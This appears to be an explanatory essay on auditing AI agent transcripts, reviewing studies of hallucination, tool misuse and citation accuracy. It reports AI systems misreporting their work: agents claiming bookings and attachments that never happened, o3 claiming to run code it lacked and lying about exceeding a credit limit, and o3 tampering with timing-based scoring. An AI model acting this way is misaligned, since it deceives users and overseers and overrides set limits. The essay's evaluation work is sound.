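A benchmark score records only how a run ended, while the transcript shows which tools the model called, what they returned and what the model wrote between calls. A reader can find a correct answer that the search results didn't support, such as one about a board game when the search found only a district of Venice, or an agent that reported sending a message it never sent. But reading transcripts takes time, so the samples are usually small, and readers have to decide what counts as an invention. If another language model does the reading, its mistakes affect the results. The written reasoning in a transcript can also mislead, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

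### Two hundred ReAct transcripts

In 2022, Yao and colleagues randomly selected 50 HotpotQA transcripts with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones from each of two methods, ReAct and chain of thought, and labelled by hand what had happened in each transcript.

| | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
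| **Wrong answers** | | |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | n/a |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

Hallucination was the main cause of chain of thought's failures but caused none of ReAct's. Nearly half of ReAct's wrong answers came from faulty reasoning, which includes runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and tool call. In almost a quarter, the searches found nothing useful and the model had trouble writing a better query.

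The two methods had almost the same accuracy on this benchmark. But if the samples were representative, about 44% of chain of thought's answers, right or wrong, relied on something invented, compared with less than 2% of ReAct's.

The true rate of invention in ReAct's failures could be above zero even though a sample of 50 contained none. If the rate were 6%, a sample that size would still contain none about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). Even 6% would be far below 56%. The comparison of correct answers is much weaker because it rests on three transcripts against seven, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

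The labels also involved judgement. Each failure got one label, but a model that finds nothing and then makes something up has arguably failed in two ways. ReAct's designers chose the labels, and they could tell which method they were reading because only ReAct's transcripts contain searches. This seems unlikely to explain the whole 56-point gap, but it might explain some of it.

### When a search through cases replaces a proof

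Access to a tool can also change how a model argues for its answer. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied models that called Python correctly, got valid results and gave the right answer, but left out the reasoning that would justify it. They call this tool-induced myopia. In their main example, a model without tools derives the minimum of an expression step by step, but with Python it tries many values and reports the smallest result.

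This is a failure of support, the third of the four links in grounding. A program's output proves the answer if the program checked every possible case, but is only evidence for it if the program checked a few thousand out of infinitely many. Using code for an exact calculation within a complete argument doesn't count as myopia.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used a language model to select 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without a code interpreter. Besides the accuracy of the final answers, they measured three things about the reasoning, using only solutions that reached the right answer:

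- **Missing steps:** the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- **Preference:** how often GPT-5, acting as judge, found fewer errors in one version of a solution than in the other.
- **Step score:** a rating from a small model trained to grade individual steps of mathematical reasoning.

| Average of seven models | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
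| Missing steps | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Preferred by the judge | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Step score | 76.7% | 71.1% |

GPT-5 also sorted the errors by type. With Python, arithmetic and algebra mistakes became rarer, but logic errors, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common in nearly every model. Fewer solutions were free of errors with Python than without it.

The averages all point towards weaker reasoning with the tool, but the differences are modest and may come partly from the choice of problems. A model with Python solves more problems, and the additional ones are probably harder. For example, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 45.1% without Python to 64.4% with it, so at least 30% of its correct answers with Python were to problems it had got wrong without it. Its arguments on those problems may be thinner because the problems are harder.

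Difficulty could also explain why the judge's preference for the version without tools grew with the number of tool calls, since hard problems tend to need more calls. Claude Opus 4 doesn't fit the pattern. It used Python on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, yet the judge preferred its solutions with the tool by 58.6% to 41.3%. The judge also slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with the tool. GPT-5, the judge, was one of the seven models under test, so it judged its own solutions too.

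To check the automatic measures, the researchers read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). This confirms that the fault exists but is weak evidence of how common it is, since these were the solutions most likely to have it. Weaker models often revealed it with phrases such as "let's verify programmatically", while GPT-5 tended to substitute the code's output for a derivation without comment.

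Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1, one of which was a single-sentence instruction to treat code and its results only as helpful hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge then preferred the new solutions to the old ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% the model scored without Python.

The other remedy was preference training (DPO) on pairs of solutions with the same results. The better solution in each pair reached them by reasoning, and the worse one relied on the tool. Accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%, the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and the judge preferred the new solutions in 58.2% of comparisons. The training clearly changed the style of the solutions, but one of the three measures of reasoning, the step score, got worse, falling from 85.9% to 83.3%. The step score also fell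 with the added sentence.

### Code that confirms an answer already reached

In some transcripts, the model writes down its answer before it calls a tool, which shows that it had already settled on that answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this confirmatory tool use.

In their example, a person picks four numbers from one to ten, and a lottery then draws four. Matching at least two wins a prize, and matching all four wins the grand prize. The task is to find the chance that a person who won a prize won the grand prize, and to give the numerator plus the denominator of that fraction. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, counted 90 draws with two matches, 24 with three and one with four. That makes 115 winning draws and a chance of 1/115, so the answer is 116. The model rechecked several of these figures and only then wrote a Python program "to verify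 the counts". The program returned 116.

Su and colleagues searched for this pattern with a simple rule that flags a transcript if the final value appears in the reasoning before the first call to Python. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the rule flagged 81% of the transcripts from Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a related model. The flagged transcripts required 1.77 times as much computation as the others. Su and colleagues chose this model and benchmark because the pattern was especially clear there, so 81% is not a typical rate.

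The tool's output fully supports the final answer in such a run, but the answer didn't come from the tool. The call may still be useful, because a check can catch a mistake. If the program had returned 117, the model might have found an error in its counting. An experimenter would have to change the returned value to find out, as in the experiments with corrupted tools. The rule can also miss cases, because a model may have settled on an answer without writing it down.

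### Tracing where a correct value gets lost

*From Proof to Program* needed a judge because no ordinary program can decide whether a mathematical argument is complete. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) avoided judges by using PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water and always gives the same output for the same input. Agents used it to answer 158 multiple-choice questions, most of which ask for a number, such as the pH after a certain step. The wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so estimating doesn't help. No model got more than 46.2% right without the simulator.

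PHREEQC's reports can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. To keep the model's input short, many agent systems save such long output to a file and let the model open the parts it needs. Zhang and colleagues compared this with pasting the report, cut to at most 100,000 characters, into the model's input. In the file version, the model received a list of the report's sections and could read any of them.

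They then ran all 11,007 of the agents' simulations again and searched everything each agent had read. For each question with a numerical answer, this established whether the agent had computed the correct value, whether it had seen that value, and whether it had answered with it:

accuracy = p · s · c + u

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent computed the correct value, s is the share of those runs in which it saw the value, and c is the share of runs meeting both conditions in which it then gave the right answer. The last term, u, covers correct answers that agents gave without ever seeing the value, mostly by guessing or choosing the nearest option.

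| | GPT-5.2, report pasted in | GPT-5.2, report in a file | GPT-5.1, report pasted in | GPT-5.1, report in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed the correct value (p) | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| Saw it, if computed (s) | 96.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 85.3% |
| Answered with it, if seen (c) | 95.3% | 82.4% | 94.4% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy on all 158 questions | 67.7% | 58.0% | 65.8% | 55.5% |

The agents computed the correct value about as often in both versions. For GPT-5.2, the product p · s · c falls from 60% to 47% when the report is in a file. Most of that fall comes from runs where the agent had the right number but didn't use it.

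The reason is that an agent can ask PHREEQC to write chosen quantities to a second file, with more digits than the main report. When the report was also in a file, three GPT models left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs and usually read their own file instead. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was the correct option. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file, cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750. GPT-5.2 made this error in 26 of the 35 runs where it was possible, and GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which seldom skipped the report, made it in one of 35.

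A further experiment ruled out differences in the simulations as the cause. Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions just after the first successful simulation, then continued each run three times with the report pasted in and three times with it in a file. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the file.

Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help. They still skipped the report about as often and chose the truncated option in about seven out of ten cases. Telling them that the report was authoritative and that they should take the value from it did help. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 then skipped it in less than 2% of runs, and gave the right answer about 99% of the time once they had seen the correct value. But the instruction also warned that numbers in the other files could match a neighbouring option, so it nearly described the trap. Pasting in the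 report whenever it was short enough worked about as well, and a developer could do that without knowing in advance which file matters.

A difference of 0.001 in pH would rarely matter outside a multiple-choice test. More generally, a model's score can hide a failure to use the report. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42% of runs but lost no accuracy overall, because it computed the correct value more often in the file version. Anyone looking only at its score would have concluded that saving the report to a file did no harm. When it was told to use the report, its accuracy rose by about eight points to 81.6%.

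### Reports of actions that never happened

When an agent books flights or sends emails, the user usually learns what happened from the agent's own account. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) compared such accounts with what the agents had done. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three unnamed models 12 everyday tasks, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each model. The institutes mainly tested whether agents leak private information, but staff also read a tenth of the transcripts to look for unusual behaviour.

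In one run, the agent had to book a flight and enter it in a calendar. It clicked the "Pay" button on the booking site. The tool's response included a suggestion to take a snapshot of the page, but the agent only waited. It then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment, although no tool had returned one. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It created two events in a real Google Calendar, with flight numbers, times and a reservation number, and told the user that the booking was complete.

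In terms of the four links, the calls worked and returned accurate results, but those results did not support the answer. The calendar entries make the error worse, because a user who checks the calendar will find what looks like independent confirmation.

Other false reports were smaller. One agent told a new employee that the staff handbook was attached to an email that had no attachment. Two steps earlier, it had noted that it couldn't read the file and wouldn't be able to attach it. Another agent recognised that it must not tell a customer about internal warnings on the customer's account, but it included them in a message to the customer and then recorded that it had not revealed them. Someone who read only that agent's reasoning would have concluded that it had followed the rules.

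Baek and colleagues present these as examples and don't estimate how often false reports occur. Their main results came from a language model that answered between 5 and 15 yes-or-no questions about each task, such as whether the email contained a password. Its answers matched those of human readers on 99.3% of the questions in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. Agreement was probably high because most questions were factual. The model detected the missing handbook, for instance, because the call that sent the email listed no attachment.

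The judge had more difficulty when a step had never taken place. One agent had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing sensitive details, but it read only the problems' titles. The judge gave it credit for protecting the details, but the human reader decided that the test didn't apply because the agent had never seen them.

The test environment could also mislead the agent. A language model played the user, and in one flight-booking run the agent said it couldn't find the reservation. In reply, the simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price. Anyone who looked only at the final outcome would have blamed the agent for relying on false information that the test had supplied.

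In another run, the booking site didn't open. The agent correctly inferred that it was in a test environment and decided to make up reservation details and add the flights to the calendar. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that wrongly made the same assumption, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and carried on with their tasks.

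### What o3 said it had done

The research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 and reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) that the model often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. In such cases the model makes up both the tool call and its result. The claim can be convincing because o3 does have a code interpreter in other settings.

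OpenAI's system card for o3 describes a different kind of false report, about actions the model did take. In a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, the model had 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change the limit, but it raised the limit to 500. When an administrator later asked about the unusual use of credits, the model said it had stayed within the original limit and gave a false explanation for its experiment's success. Apollo's tests push the model strongly to pursue a given goal, so they show what o3 could do under pressure rather than how often it would do so in normal use.

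METR, another research organisation, found that o3 had tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, where it had to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time. Judged by score alone, these would have been excellent results. METR found the tampering by examining what the model had done, and scored those experiments as zero.

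A model's false report may be a mistake or a deliberate deception, and its written reasoning sometimes helps to tell them apart. In a post about o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, Halstead and Westover describe asking it to carry out an algorithm by hand, exactly as written. They argue that if a model doesn't write out its reasoning, a false claim to have done such a task could be a hallucination, an attempt to please or a deception. In a reasoning model, the text before the answer can show that the model knew it hadn't done what it was about to claim.

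In a section added to the o3 system card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that automatic monitors looking for safety problems in an agent's behaviour did substantially better when they could read its chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and final output. The monitors that read the chain of thought generally improved as it got longer. OpenAI also found that, for long chains of thought, o3 followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning only about 1% of the time, which suggests that it would have had difficulty disguising its reasoning on request.

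That makes the reasoning useful evidence, but it can still be incomplete or wrong. GPT-5 often replaced a derivation with a program's output without mentioning it, and the agent that leaked the customer's account warnings wrote that it hadn't. For claims about actions, the calls and returns are better evidence because the software, not the model, records them.

### Hundreds of emails to strangers

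Agents can also spread false statements well beyond the person who gave them the task. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reviews emails from four Claude models, all released in 2025, that took part in the AI Village, a project in which agents work towards open-ended goals. One goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and the other Claude agents helped promote it by email.

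Over two weeks, AI Digest's agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors, invented claims or possibly lies. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

This was one project with unusually open-ended goals and little supervision, so its share of false emails doesn't apply to an agent that answers customers from a database. But unlike the simulated tasks, it involved real recipients, and a charity that received a false email had no transcript to check it against.

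### Do research agents' citations support their claims?

Research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. Readers can check a claim by following its citation, and auditors have done this to measure how well the claims match their sources.

A citation can fail because the link doesn't work, the page is about something else, or the page is relevant but doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scored these three things separately for 14 language models. The links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy, which measures whether the page supports the claim, was the lowest of the three scores for every provider. It also fell when the agents searched more, while the other two scores stayed about the same. Readers who only check that a few links lead to relevant pages could therefore overestimate how well the sources support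 the claims.

Estimates of how often citations support the claims they accompany vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) split the answers of search engines and research agents into individual statements, compared these with their sources, and found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across the systems. On an earlier benchmark, summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Deep Research scored 78% and Claude with search scored 94%. These studies used different questions and methods, so their figures can't be used to rank the systems, but even at 94%, about one citation in 17 doesn't properly support its claim.

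*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are fabricated, and that tests of whether citations support their claims usually assume the cited page exists. This assumption can inflate their results. Suppose 90% of a system's working citations support their claims, but 13% of all its cited addresses are fabricated. A test that leaves out the fabricated ones will report 90%, when the true share is 0.87 × 0.90, or about 78%.

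*ReportBench* (2025), which has research agents write surveys of academic literature, distinguishes invented references from statements that depart from a real source. In one example of the second kind, OpenAI's Deep Research credited "Kulkarni et al." with a method for training models to write database queries and cited a particular section of a paper. The section describes the method, but the paper has no author named Kulkarni. A researcher called Kulkarni had published on the same subject, in a paper that the report didn't cite.

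In the *ReportBench* example, the model probably remembered Kulkarni's work from training and attached the name to the source it had found. If so, only the description of the method in that sentence came from the source, and the name did not. A reader who checked the citation would find the method there and might well not think to check the authors.

A report can mislead by leaving things out, even if every claim in it is supported. Venkit and colleagues found that research agents gave highly one-sided answers to contested questions. An agent could quote five sources accurately and ignore five that reach the opposite conclusion, and checking each claim against its citation wouldn't reveal the omission.

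*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a full log of an agent's searches shows what the agent did but often not which source supports which claim, or how. If a run opens 80 pages and produces a report with 200 claims, a reader who has only the log would have to work out the connections. The paper proposes that agents record a link from each important claim to the specific evidence for it.

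Systems that divide the work among several agents add another place for errors. Typically one agent plans the research, several others search and write notes, and another turns the notes into a report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human annotators compare each sentence of the report with the plan, the notes and a list of verified web addresses, but not with the original web pages. If a note wrongly gives 1933 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened and the writing agent repeats it, the report is faithful to the notes. The agent that wrote the note made the mistake, and finding it requires comparing the note with the web page.
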